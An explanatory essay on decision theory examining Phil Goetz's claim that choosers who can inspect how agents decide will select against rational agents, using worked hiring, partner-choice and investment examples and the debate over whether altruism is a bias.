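# Whether rational agents lose out when others choose them by inspecting how they decide

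## Rational agents, biases and being chosen for how one decides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. Textbook examples involve bets, investments or medical treatments, but agents also choose other agents. Employers choose staff, lenders choose borrowers, voters choose representatives, and people choose spouses and business partners. The chooser often cares less about any single act than about the kind of agent it is getting, and it may have evidence of that before the agent has done anything. It is therefore possible that deciding well, by the standards of decision theory, makes an agent a poor candidate.

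Suppose an employer with one post to fill can see how much each applicant cares about the firm. One applicant pursues his own aims efficiently and will do for the firm only what the contract makes worth his while. Another will do more. The employer has an obvious reason to prefer the second. Phil Goetz, in *Rationalists lose when others choose* (2009), generalized from cases like this one and concluded that powerful choosers who can look inside other agents will select against rationality. Whether the first applicant loses, and whether his rationality is to blame if he does, depends on what "rational", "biased" and "lose" mean, and the literature uses each of these words in more than one sense.

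### Expected utility

The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. The agent gives each possible outcome o a utility, U(o), which is a number that measures how much the agent wants that outcome. To evaluate an act A, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by P_A(o), the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A, and adds up the results: EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o). It then picks the act with the highest expected utility.

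The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. If the walker takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome she values at 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it at home, she gets wet if it rains (0) and walks dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (10). Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has 5, so she takes it. An agent that chooses the option with the highest expected utility is an expected-utility maximiser.

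The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose a second walker ranks the three outcomes just as the first does, but gives them 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0 because she minds a soaking less. For her, leaving the umbrella comes to 4.4 and taking it comes to 4, so she should leave it.

An observer who sees someone set out without an umbrella could explain it in three ways. The walker may have the second set of utilities. She may have the first set but think rain less likely, since at a probability of 0.4 leaving the umbrella is worth 6 to her. Or she may have the first set, believe that rain has a probability of 0.6, and leave the umbrella anyway because she never carries one. Agents can therefore differ in what they value, what they believe, and how they get from these to an act. A decision procedure is the whole rule that takes an agent from its values and beliefs to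 an act.

Only the last of the three walkers departs from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. If an employer dislikes what an applicant wants, that is not evidence that the applicant is irrational.

### Utility and material payoff

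Utility is easy to confuse with money. *Decision Theory FAQ*, by the blogger crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of a choice between a certain million dollars and a 50% chance of three million. The gamble pays more on average, at 1.5 million. But someone with no money might assign a utility of 0 to nothing, 1,000 to one million and 1,500 to three million. The gamble then has an expected utility of 750, compared with 1,000 for the certain million, so he maximises expected utility by taking the certain million.

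Expected-utility theory doesn't require selfish preferences, so a parent who would die to save a child can be an expected-utility maximiser. Material payoff is what an agent actually receives, which may be money, safety or, in evolutionary models, offspring. A material-payoff maximiser is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is its own material payoff alone. Much of the dispute about whether choosers punish rationality comes from treating all expected-utility maximisers as material-payoff maximisers.

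The word "bias" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean a systematic departure from what would best serve the agent's own aims, or from what would maximise its material payoff. The parent is biased in the second sense, but perhaps not in the first.

Whether an agent is biased against its own aims also depends on how those aims are identified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that, in the usage that followed the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 redefinition of utility, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about. On that definition, a worker who always gives in to his boss ranks giving in above refusing. He cannot be biased against his own aims, because the theorist infers his aims from his conduct. Other theorists take preferences to be states of mind, which a person's conduct can fail to serve. Calling a worker irrationally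 devoted to an employer requires this second view or an outside measure such as the worker's income.

### Best replies and the Prisoner's Dilemma

When other agents are involved, the best act usually depends on what they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* begins with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, or catch a hare alone. A shared stag is worth 2 to each, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Each hunter's best reply (the strategy with the highest payoff against what the other is doing) is therefore to hunt whichever animal the other is hunting.

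A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. The hunters' game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both settle for hares. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* describes an equilibrium as a situation in which each player acts optimally given what he expects of the others, and these expectations are correct. If the players end up anywhere else, at least one of them has either chosen badly or misjudged another player, and better information about the others can correct only the misjudgement.

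Better information of the ordinary kind does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which two players each lay a card face down in front of a banker. Each card means "cooperate" or "defect", and the banker pays the players as follows, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
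| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best reply to either choice, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Seeing the other player's choice would not change this reasoning. An unenforced promise to cooperate would not change it either, since a player who believed the promise would do best to defect and take the 5.

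The argument assumes a one-shot encounter that has no effect on anyone's reputation, and it assumes that the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are utilities. It does not assume that the players are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two saints. Mother Teresa wants to feed the children of Calcutta, and an imaginary Mother Juanita wants to feed those of Bogotá. An aid agency gives most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's, and least if each nominates her own. Each saint does best for her children by naming her own city, whatever the other does, so together they bring in the smallest donation. If the payoffs are instead sums of money, and the players care about each other as well as about money, they may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. Experiments and evolutionary models usually use money or offspring as payoffs, and the proof that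 defecting is the better choice then applies directly only to players who maximise those payoffs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) discusses an optional version of the game, in which either player can decline to play with the other. Both then receive some amount between the payoff for mutual defection and the payoff for mutual cooperation. If that amount is 2, a player who expects the other to defect will decline, because she can get at most 1 by playing. If she expects cooperation, she will play, because she can get at least 3. Defection is still the better choice for anyone who plays, but others will decline to play with someone they recognise as a defector.

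Being chosen is not always a benefit, though. Suppose the chooser maximises her own material payoff and can tell cooperators from defectors. She turns the defector away, plays with the cooperator, and defects. She gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, while the rejected defector keeps his 2.

### Reputation and inspection

A chooser can recognise a defector by looking at what he has done, through references, credit records or gossip, or by finding out how he decides. Only the second counts as inspection here. It means learning an agent's utility function, biases or decision procedure, perfectly or with some error, before choosing that agent.

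Reputation gives even a thoroughly selfish agent a reason to behave well, since next year's employer may hear about this year's work. Goetz's post had offered revenge as an example of useful irrationality, and many readers objected that revenge is rational among people who will meet again. Goetz granted this and restricted his claim to one-shot cases. The restriction is needed because, in repeated dealings, a record of good conduct may show only that the agent expected to be watched. An employer filling a post that nobody can supervise wants to know what the applicant will do when good conduct no longer benefits them, and past conduct is weak evidence of that.

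How well others can inspect the way an agent decides is partly an empirical question. The philosopher David Gauthier used "transparency" to mean that an agent's intentions are completely visible to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nobody thinks human beings are transparent in this sense, but people predict one another well enough to count as "translucent". Firms and governments, which may have to deliberate in public before they act, may be easier to read than individuals.

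To rely on what he sees, the chooser also has to see the decision procedure the agent will use later, because a present intention may not last. An applicant may sincerely intend, on the day of the interview, to work hard without supervision. But if he reconsiders at every step, and slacking turns out to benefit him once he has the job, he will drop the intention. The employer will then have hired the wrong person, even though he read the intention correctly.

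### Three ways of losing

An agent can lose in three ways: the chooser takes someone else, the agent ends up with a lower material payoff than the rival, or it ends up with less of what it wants. An agent loses in the third way if it gets less, by its own utility function, than it would have got with the rival's character in place of its own. The comparison has to stay within one agent because different people's utilities have no common scale: an outcome worth 10 to Alice and one worth 10 to Bob need not be equally good in any sense.

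All three are best read as averages over many cases, so that luck does not count. crazy88 and the co-author cite the textbook example of King Carl of Sweden, who in 1700 attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision turned out right, but it was still irrational because he had no good reason to expect the blizzard.

Suppose the employer's post pays £50,000 a year, and any applicant who fails to get it will earn £40,000 elsewhere. The post also brings constant requests for unpaid extra work, which would cost the worker the equivalent of £15,000 and be worth £40,000 to the firm. Adam wants only money and will refuse the requests. Beth values each pound the firm gains at half a pound of her own, so the extra work is worth £20,000 to her, and she will do it gladly. Colin also wants only money, but he cannot say no to a superior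 and does not foresee this when he applies. The employer sees all of this and would choose either Beth or Colin over Adam.

| | Gets the post | Material payoff | Own utility | Own utility with the rival's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** (against either) | no | 40 | 40 | 35 or 40 |
| **Beth** (against Adam) | yes | 35 | 55 | 40 or 50 |
| **Colin** (against Adam) | yes | 35 | 35 | 40 or 50 |

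The last column has two figures in each row because two applicants of the same character would look alike to the employer, and either might get the post. Adam loses only by the first measure. He ends up with more money than whoever beat him, and a character like Colin's or Beth's would not have made him any richer. Beth has less money than Adam but more of what she wants. Colin won the contest but is worse off for it by both of the other measures.

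One commenter on Goetz's post argued that an applicant who fails this kind of inspection has not lost anything by being rational or irrational, because rationality concerns decisions and nothing he decides on the day can change what a brain scan will find. That seems right as a defence of the applicant's reasoning, but he still doesn't get the job, and the defence is less convincing if he could have worked on his character in earlier years.

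The figures in the table also depend heavily on what the extra work costs. If it cost £5,000 instead of £15,000, Beth and Colin would each take home £45,000 to Adam's £40,000. If Adam were unable to refuse, as Colin is, he would earn either £45,000 or £40,000, which is never less than he earns now and possibly more. He would then lose by all three measures. He would lose to Beth because of what he wants, since she maximises expected utility as consistently as he does. That can't explain why he would lose to Colin, who wants exactly what Adam wants and differs only in being worse at getting it.

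## The argument that choosers prefer biased agents

Goetz published *Rationalists lose when others choose* on the discussion site LessWrong on 16 June 2009, and the site's archive lists it with a score of −8 and 58 comments (LessWrong, 2009). Readers of the site had been arguing over the idea that *rationality is systematized winning*. Goetz had already offered a counterexample in which a God penalises people for being rational, and critics had objected to the God. Employers and lovers make better counterexamples because they need not have anything against rationality itself. They want someone who will serve them well, and Goetz thinks this is enough to put rational agents at a disadvantage.

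Much of the early criticism concerned one word. Goetz had defined rationality as optimising expected "selfish" utility, and readers pointed out that a rational agent need not be selfish. He removed the word and added a longer version of the argument that does not depend on it. That version has five premises:

1. Choosers control things that agents need.
2. Choosers can observe agents' biases or utility functions.
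3. Whatever decision procedure an agent uses, a chooser would prefer an agent with the same procedure plus a bias towards the chooser.
4. Choosers act on this preference.
5. An agent with such a bias departs from maximising its own utility.

If all five are true, choosers will select against agents that maximise their own utility.

Goetz complained that his critics were comparing a rational person with an "altruistic idiot". He wanted them to compare two people who use the same decision function F, one of whom also has excess altruism. A rational agent may be generous, but he saw no reason for a powerful boss to choose a merely generous agent when a self-sacrificing one was available.

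Premises 3 and 5 are the contested ones. A chooser might gain more from an agent who reasons well than from one biased in her favor, and the supposed bias might be part of what the agent values. Goetz admits that it is tricky to define irrational altruism as anything other than a utility function that values altruism. The other premises concern how much power choosers have, what they can see and how they respond, all of which vary a good deal between markets.

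In his examples, the employer and the lover would both rather have someone irrationally altruistic. He also says that an official who grants security clearances should prefer an emotional patriot to a rational one, because the rational patriot might reverse his opinion after learning one new fact. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a single new fact is more likely to be wrong or misunderstood than all of a person's previous experience, so a rational person would seldom change much because of it. This objection weakens the example but doesn't refute it, because the official is worried about the rare case in which the patriot does reverse his opinion.

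The remaining examples concern the future. Brain scans might show employers how much weight an applicant gives to other people's interests, and software agents might exchange source code. Powerful agents might also manufacture others to meet their needs, and could avoid making them rational. Goetz expects the powerful to reward weaker agents for rewriting their utility functions, or to replace them with agents whose utility functions already suit the powerful. He thinks the agents that remain would be less like individuals and more like "subroutines" of whoever chose them, and that an ant is already like this. He accepts calling this either altruistic bias or a loss of individuality. One commenter replied that they could want to help their spouse achieve her goals without becoming her subroutine.

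### A hiring example

As an illustration, suppose that an employer pays a fixed wage of 30 and cannot make it depend on effort. A worker who works at effort level e brings her 10e, at a cost to himself of e²/2, so each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. If she hires nobody, she and the applicants all get 0. A worker who gives her profit a weight of w, and his own material payoff a weight of 1, chooses the effort that maximises

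30 − e²/2 + w(10e − 30).

The maximum is at e = 10w. A selfish worker (w = 0) therefore does nothing once he has the job, and a worker who cares about the employer's profit as much as his own payoff (w = 1) works at level 10. The employer can see w before she hires.

| Weight on employer's profit (w) | Effort | Employer's profit | Worker's material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30, so she does not hire | 0, without the job |
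| 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 0.775 | 7.75 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 70 | −20 |

The worker with w = 0.3 does best materially. He is just devoted enough for the employer to break even on him. If a selfish person could choose his character before applying, and had no rivals, he would choose to care about the employer a little.

If he had rivals, he would have to care more. The employer prefers an applicant with w = 0.5 to one with w = 0.3, so any applicant who can change his own character has a reason to raise his w slightly above his rivals'. This stops at a w of about 0.775, where the effort costs the worker 30 and the wage only just covers it, so the winner is no better off than the applicants he beat.

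People who adjust their characters for material gain will not go past that point, but the employer would like them to. If she finds someone who already has w = 1, perhaps because of his upbringing, she will hire him and make 70. He ends up 20 worse off materially than the selfish applicant she turned away. He may not regret taking the job, since his own utility is −20 + 70 = 50, compared with 0 if the post had stayed empty.

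### When the choosers compete

The employer can hold the wage at 30 because she has the only post and many people want it. If several employers were bidding for each devoted worker instead, they would raise the wage until he brought them no profit. The worker with w = 0.5 would earn 50 and keep 37.5 after the cost of his effort, and the one with w = 1 would earn 100 and keep 50. Still nobody would hire the selfish worker, so he would end up with a lower material payoff as well as no job. Competition between choosers stops them from exploiting the agents they choose and increases the reward for being the kind of agent they want.

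Bowles, Gintis and Osborne (2001), in *Incentive-Enhancing Preferences*, reach a similar result in a fuller model of employment. They call a preference incentive-enhancing if it leads a worker to work harder at every wage. If employers can tell which workers have more of such a preference, and compete for them, those workers will earn more. But the less desirable workers also find jobs, at lower pay. Where wages can adjust, then, having the wrong character may only reduce a worker's salary, whereas Goetz writes as if selection meant acceptance or rejection.

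Goetz also says that powerful people don't want others to achieve their own goals. A commenter thought this was wrong in nearly all the cases he cared about, since his lover probably did want him to achieve his goals and his employer was at worst indifferent. But Goetz's argument works even if the employer is indifferent, because the employer in the example has nothing against her workers and still profits from every increase in w. The argument is weaker for the lover, since someone who cares about her partner's welfare loses something when he sacrifices too much for her.

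Biologists have studied markets in which everyone both chooses and is chosen. Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, discusses how individuals who differ in generosity and can pick their partners may compete for the most altruistic ones, which can escalate altruism and leave non-altruists ostracised. Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, worked out that if individuals lose nothing by changing partners, cooperation rises until they give up as much as they gain from it. They then do no better than if they had never cooperated, just as the worker with w = 0.775 has a job that is worth nothing to him.

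A reviewer's report on the paper, published with Akcay (2018), *A nice twist on partner choice theory*, gives the payoff function. An individual who cooperates at level x loses cx², where c is a constant, and gains an amount equal to the partner's level of cooperation. Two partners who both cooperate at level x therefore get x − cx² each. This payoff is highest at x = 1/(2c) and falls to zero at x = 1/c, so a complete runaway takes them to twice the level that would be best for both.

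The result depends on everyone applying the same standard regardless of their own quality. Geoffroy and colleagues also let individuals adjust their choosiness to their own level of cooperation. The most cooperative individuals then tend to pair with one another, and a pair of extreme cooperators does worse than a pair cooperating at the optimal level. As a result, the optimal level evolves when individuals lose almost nothing by changing partners.

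Akcay, who handled the paper's review, points to two things that can restrain escalation even when standards are fixed. An individual who rejects a partner may die before finding another. The partners still available also tend to be worse than average, because cooperative ones spend more of their time in partnerships. Both apply to people looking for work or a spouse, though for them the first is usually impatience rather than the risk of death. A worker doesn't need to be more devoted than every rival if they can wait and have other offers, or if the prospective employer can't keep searching.

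### Contracts as a substitute for bias

The employer in the example needs a devoted worker because she can't pay for effort. If she and the worker could both verify what he produces, she could charge a selfish worker a fee of 50 for the post and let him keep all the output. He would then maximise 10e − e²/2 − 50 by working at level 10. He would produce 100, bear an effort cost of 50 and pay the fee, so he would break even and the employer would get 50.

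She would also get 50 from a worker with w = 1 if she paid him a wage of 50 to cover the cost of his effort, so his devotion would gain her nothing extra. At the original wage of 30 she makes 70 from him, but the additional 20 is his loss. A biased worker is therefore better for her than a selfish one with a good contract only if he does things that no contract can cover, or if he accepts a loss.

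The fee requires a worker who has 50 to spare and can bear the risk of a bad year. Much work also cannot be specified in a contract. A hospital can contract for a nurse's hours but not easily for her kindness to a patient who will not remember it. Goetz's argument applies most strongly to jobs like nursing, and to friendship and marriage, where writing down the terms might spoil the relationship.

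Between a complete contract and none at all there is the threat of dismissal, which is what Bowles and colleagues model. Their employer can contract for hours but has only an imperfect measure of effort, and she dismisses anyone she catches shirking. The worker raises his effort until the cost of a little more equals what it saves him in risk:

∂u/∂e = (v − z) · dτ/de

Here u is the worker's utility in the job, which falls as effort rises, v is the value of the job to him, z is the value of his position if he loses the job, and τ(e) is the probability of dismissal at effort e. Both sides are negative, because more effort is unpleasant and makes dismissal less likely. If v equals z, he has nothing to lose and will not work. The employer must therefore leave even a thoroughly selfish worker better off than he would be elsewhere.

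Several traits make this arrangement cheaper for the employer. A patient worker puts more value on still having the job next year. It also helps if he believes that effort affects his fate. Shame at being unemployed and a distaste for handouts make dismissal worse for him. None of these traits is a bias towards the employer, and a selfish expected-utility maximiser could have any of them. A fatalist who underestimates how far hard work protects his job serves both himself and his employer badly. But she would prefer a worker who overestimated it to one who judged it correctly, so she is not looking for accuracy.

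Employers seem to pay for personality. Bowles and colleagues report research by Osborne that used personality measures taken before people started work, to avoid mistaking the effects of success for its causes. Among young American women, one standard deviation more fatalism was associated with 6.7% lower wages, after controlling for schooling, IQ, experience, number of children and parents' status. In British data, one standard deviation more aggression at school at age 11 predicted 7.6% lower wages, and one standard deviation more withdrawal predicted 3.3% lower wages.

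In high-status occupations, aggression raised men's wages by 14.5% and lowered women's by 7.2%. In low-status occupations, it lowered men's wages by 9%. These figures do not suggest that employers simply reward submission. Bowles and colleagues conclude that the traits that raise wages depend on the job and may differ between men and women. The data include no measure of devotion to an employer, and they can't separate traits that employers looked for from traits that made people more productive. They support the claim that choosers act on character, but provide little evidence on whether choosers favour people who are biased towards them. They also do not show that the people chosen benefit. Bowles and colleagues note that, unlike cognitive skills, incentive-enhancing traits need not improve the welfare of the people who have them.

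Some choosers want agents with a bias that does not concern the chooser. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that bureaucrats should be biased, sometimes in favour of their clients and sometimes against them. For a range of bureaucracies, officials who are biased against clients produce more efficient outcomes. But an employer can select only from those who apply, and Prendergast also finds that applicants need not have the bias the organisation wants.

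A commenter on Goetz's post raised a more basic doubt about whether choosers act on their preference for bias. No employer gets to choose between Joe and an otherwise identical Joe who cares more about the boss. Real applicants differ in many ways, and ability may matter more than devotion. Suppose one applicant in the hiring example produces 20 for each unit of effort instead of 10, but has a w of only 0.2. He will work at level 4 and bring the employer a profit of 50. An ordinary worker with w = 0.7 brings her 40, so she hires the more able applicant even though he is less devoted.

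Goetz could answer that devotion still helps, other things being equal, and that a small advantage repeated over many choices amounts to selection. That is reasonable, but the argument then establishes only a tendency, which is weaker the more the choosers care about other things.

### What choosers can observe

The employer in the example reads w perfectly and for free. Suppose instead that half the applicants have w = 0.5, half are selfish, and a test identifies each kind correctly with probability q. If she hired at random, she would lose an average of 5 per worker. If she hires everyone who passes the test, she makes an average of 20q − 30(1 − q) per worker, so even a fairly poor test is worth using if it is cheap and q exceeds 0.6. At q = 0.8 she makes 10 per hire, but she has to test an average of two applicants to find one who passes, so the test is not worth running if it costs more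 than 5 per applicant.

Errors also help selfish applicants, who collect 30 for doing nothing when they are hired by mistake. A selfish applicant can expect 30(1 − q) from applying, and a devoted one 17.5q. Selfish applicants therefore do better on average until q reaches about 0.63, even though the employer rejects them more often. If only one applicant in ten is devoted, the test has to be right about 93% of the time for the employer to profit from relying on it. The selection Goetz describes can survive imperfect inspection, but it weakens quickly when the wanted character is rare.

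Goetz relied on an article about social behaviour and the brain in *Science* (29 May 2009). He took it to show that researchers could use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity, to extract some of the parameters of a person's decision-making. He said that an exam of this kind, unlike a written one, can't be faked. But he admitted that the article gave few details and that he couldn't tell whether the researchers could extract the parameter he cared about, the value a person places on someone else's utility. The article proposes a research programme that uses mathematical models of behaviour to form and test hypotheses about what particular brain regions compute, which is a long way from an exam for job applicants.

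Later work has made the parameter easier to measure, though mostly by watching what people choose. In *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*, researchers scanned people while they judged how needy or deserving others were. About 303 days later, on average, the same people decided repeatedly whether to help others. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight each person gave to themselves, others and fairness, then tested whether the earlier judgements and brain responses predicted prosocial behaviour. An applicant who knew that a job depended on the result could choose generously in such a task and return to his usual behaviour afterwards.

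Brain measurements carry some information about altruism. In *Multimodal Imaging to Identify Brain Markers of Human Prosocial Behavior*, Ishihara, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of brain imaging with data from 15 economic games. Prosocial behaviour went with stronger connections between the two hemispheres and a larger corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins them. A review of fMRI studies, *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, describes a network spread across the brain, with no single region that an examiner could check. These are associations across groups of people, but an employer needs to rank two particular applicants, both of whom want to pass. Nothing in these studies shows that a scan could do that reliably, so the unfakeable exam of 2009 remains a conjecture.

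Goetz told one commenter that his imagined scan would reveal that an applicant lacked the usual bias, but not that an elaborate utility function made the applicant reliable anyway. Some applicants who would have served the employer perfectly well would then lose out because she lacked information about them. Exchanging source code could provide that information, and someone who manufactures an agent may not need to inspect it at all, since she can specify what she wants. The premise about observation is most plausible for agents that share their code or are made to order, and least plausible for the human applicants with whom Goetz began.

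### Whether rejection is bad luck

The commenter who defended the reasoning of applicants rejected after a brain scan compared them to a rationalist who loses his job in a depression, whose wife leaves him after discovering she is a lesbian, or who is hit by a meteor. All of them fail to get what they want because of something beyond their control. Goetz replied that the man hit by the meteor "was not hit because he was a rationalist".

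Goetz is right about the causes. The meteor would still have hit the man if he had been less rational, whereas the applicant would have got the job if his brain had been different. Another commenter thought that if applicants can't change how they appear on the scan, the employer is discriminating against a minority like any other, and that if they can change it and don't, they are not being rational.

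Goetz answered that the issue is not moot if the change requires a person to train himself to be irrational. In the hiring example, a selfish applicant with no rivals would gain 25.5 by acquiring a w of 0.3, so under expected-utility theory he should train if he would lose less than that by doing so. He will then work harder than a selfish man would. By his old standards, each extra hour will be a mistake, but the decision to train will still have been a good one. The applicant who loses out is the one who never had the chance to train, because the scan came first or his character was already fixed.

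It is less clear that such a person loses because he is rational. Like Adam and Beth, all the workers in the hiring example maximise their own utility, and the man with w = 0 would fare no better if he pursued his aims less competently. Goetz can blame the man's rationality only if giving weight to the employer's profit counts as failing to maximise one's own utility.

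## Whether a rational agent can be altruistic

Most of the people who replied to Goetz thought it doesn't count as such a failure. One wrote that the contents of utility functions are "arational", and that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants only to create more paperclips, can be rational without contradiction. It would be irrational only if it acted in ways that led to fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky and alexei likewise write in *Expected utility agent*, a reference page on LessWrong, that utilities can reflect any values, selfish or altruistic.

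Expected utility theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with pizza toppings. One person can prefer onions and another pineapple without either being wrong, but if someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, no set of numbers can represent her ranking. If she would pay a penny for each swap, she could end up three pence poorer with the pizza she started with. Caring about other people doesn't cause this problem, because a parent can rank outcomes for her child as consistently as a miser ranks sums of money.

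Some philosophers build self-interest into rationality. Korsgaard (2000), in *The Myth of Egoism*, describes an "egoistic principle" under which a rational agent maximises the satisfaction of his own desires and interests. But desires and interests can conflict. A man who gives up his career to nurse his brother may be doing what he most desires while damaging his interests, at least his financial ones. Plausibly, rationality requires him to pursue what he wants, but it doesn't follow that he should want only what benefits him.

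### Two senses of "selfish"

The dispute on LessWrong depended on the same ambiguity. One commenter asked Goetz to imagine an agent with an altruistic utility function. Goetz replied that there is no such thing. He thought an agent that values "the purring of kittens and the happy smiles of children" is still selfish, because it maximises its own utility function. He defined an unselfish agent as "one that lets you rewrite its utility function".

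In ordinary speech, a selfish person cares only, or far too much, about himself. Goetz instead called an agent selfish if it pursues its own utility function, whatever that contains. But any aim an agent acts on is its own in this sense, so every agent is selfish by definition, and "selfish" adds nothing to "utility maximiser". Goetz accepted this when a commenter pointed it out, and said he regretted using the word. Another commenter compared the argument to proving that all rationalists can breathe underwater by defining "rationalist" as "fish", and complained that the conclusion was worth stating only if "selfish" had its ordinary meaning.

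Economists had debated a similar question for decades. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked what he called definitional egoism, the view that a person maximises his own utility whenever his choices are consistent. Minkler (1997), in *The Problem with Utility*, gave the example of handing someone five dollars. If the giver maximises utility, he gives the money to satisfy his own preferences, however kind they are, and the recipient is "merely an instrument" to him. Minkler considered this a defect of utility theory. Goetz made the same inference when he wrote that a rational agent behaves altruistically only out of self-interest.

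The inference seems mistaken. A utility measures how much someone wants an outcome and isn't another thing he wants. If a man wants a stranger to eat, the stranger's meal is his aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism gives a related objection made famous by Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. Someone who gets satisfaction from helping others gets it because he already wanted them to do well, so the satisfaction can't have been his only aim.

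Some people give for the sake of the feeling, and a chooser has reason to find out who they are. Suppose a pill costs half as much as a meal and would convince a donor that a hungry child had eaten. A donor who wants only the feeling would buy the pill, while one who wants the child to eat would buy the meal. Both can be expected-utility maximisers, but only the second donor helps the child.

### Choosers who share an agent's aims

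If rationality concerns only how an agent pursues its aims, a chooser who likes those aims should want the agent to be more rational. One commenter argued that if he and his partner each value the other's utility about as much as their own, they are maximising very similar functions, so each wants the other to maximise well. His partner would prefer him to be irrational only if he gave her welfare no weight in his utility function.

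Suppose a widow wants someone to invest her savings for a year, and cares only about the average return. A bond is certain to earn her £4,000. A share has a 10% chance of earning £20,000 and a 90% chance of losing £1,000, an average gain of £1,100. The broker pays whoever places the order a commission of £500 on the share and nothing on the bond. Grace, who values each pound the widow gains at half a pound of her own, values the bond at £2,000 and the share at £550 + £500 = £1,050, so she buys the bond. Hal cares about the widow twice as much as Grace does, but he always picks the investment with the highest possible return and ignores the odds. He buys the share, which leaves the widow £2,900 worse off on average than she would be with Grace.

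The investor's skill helps the widow only if he cares about her enough. An expected-utility maximiser who gives her gains a weight of w will buy the bond if 4,000w exceeds 1,100w + 500, or when w is above about 0.17. Below that, he takes the commission, and she would be better off if he were less skilled and forgot about it.

Goetz would say that Hal is the "altruistic idiot" he had asked his critics to leave out, and that the widow should instead compare Grace with someone who reasons just as well and cares more. That comparison supports Goetz. If the broker raised the commission to £2,000, Grace would buy the share, since 550 + 2,000 is more than 2,000. With a w of 1, she would still buy the bond.

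But the more devoted Grace is as rational as the original, because they differ only in what they want. Goetz came close to admitting this when he wrote that it was "perfectly all right" with him to say that these forces select for valuing altruism, rather than for bias, because the outcome is the same either way. The outcome is the same for an applicant whom nobody hires, but the difference matters to the claim that being rational may make people unemployable and unlovable, since the applicant could become employable by wanting something different and pursuing it just as well. The remaining claim is that a chooser who can see what agents want will tend to pass over those who care little about the chooser. Rationality matters to this claim only indirectly, because a selfish agent who is good at getting what he wants is more likely to notice opportunities to take advantage of the chooser.

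Goetz also tried to keep rationality in the argument by saying that the devoted agent is only a subroutine and so not an agent. A commenter answered that two altruists need not share one utility function. If A and B both value A's happiness, they can agree on something that makes A happier and still disagree about everything else.

The same commenter noted that an altruist would normally value someone's health or happiness, not that person's utility as such. Valuing utility directly can cause a mathematical problem. Suppose Ann's utility is her own payoff a plus w times Bob's utility, and Bob's is his payoff b plus w times hers. Ann's utility is then (a + wb)/(1 − w²), which grows without limit as w approaches 1. If each of them gives weight w to the other's payoff instead, Ann's utility is a + wb, which stays finite as w approaches 1. At w = 1 Ann and Bob then want exactly the same division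 of money, though they still have separate beliefs and may disagree about how to get it.

### Telling a bias from a value

Goetz admitted that irrational altruism is hard to distinguish from altruistic values. For example, a bookkeeper named Nadia might stay late without pay whenever her boss asks, and miss choir practice as a result. She may value helping him, or she may be biased in his favour and failing to do what she really wants.

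Nadia's behaviour alone can't show whether she has a bias, because on Samuelson's definition of utility nothing she does consistently can be one. Sen objected that choices have more than one kind of motive, and he thought that a person with a single preference ordering for all purposes "must be a bit of a fool". He used the example of torture to distinguish sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes someone sick, that is sympathy, because her concern affects her own welfare. If she feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Nadia acts from sympathy if her boss's worries spoil her evening, and from commitment if she would be happier at choir but stays because she thinks colleagues should help each other.

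Minkler shows why sympathy and commitment are hard to tell apart by observing someone's choices. Suppose someone with £100 buys £20 of food for a neighbour. If she acts from strong sympathy, she wants the neighbour to have that food so much that the best use of her £100 includes it. If she acts from commitment, she follows a rule that sets aside £20 for the neighbour and spends the remaining £80 however she likes best, though she might even prefer the neighbour to go without. She buys the same things in both cases. Sen therefore thought that evidence of commitment has to include introspection and discussion, not just observed choices.

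Goetz needs an agent who departs from her own utility in someone else's favour. Whether a committed Nadia does so depends on what "utility" covers. If it covers only her own welfare, she fails to maximise it, but she has made no mistake, because she never meant to. If it covers everything that moves her to act, including her principles, she does maximise it. To show that she is biased, in the sense of departing from her own aims, one has to find something that goes wrong by her own standards.

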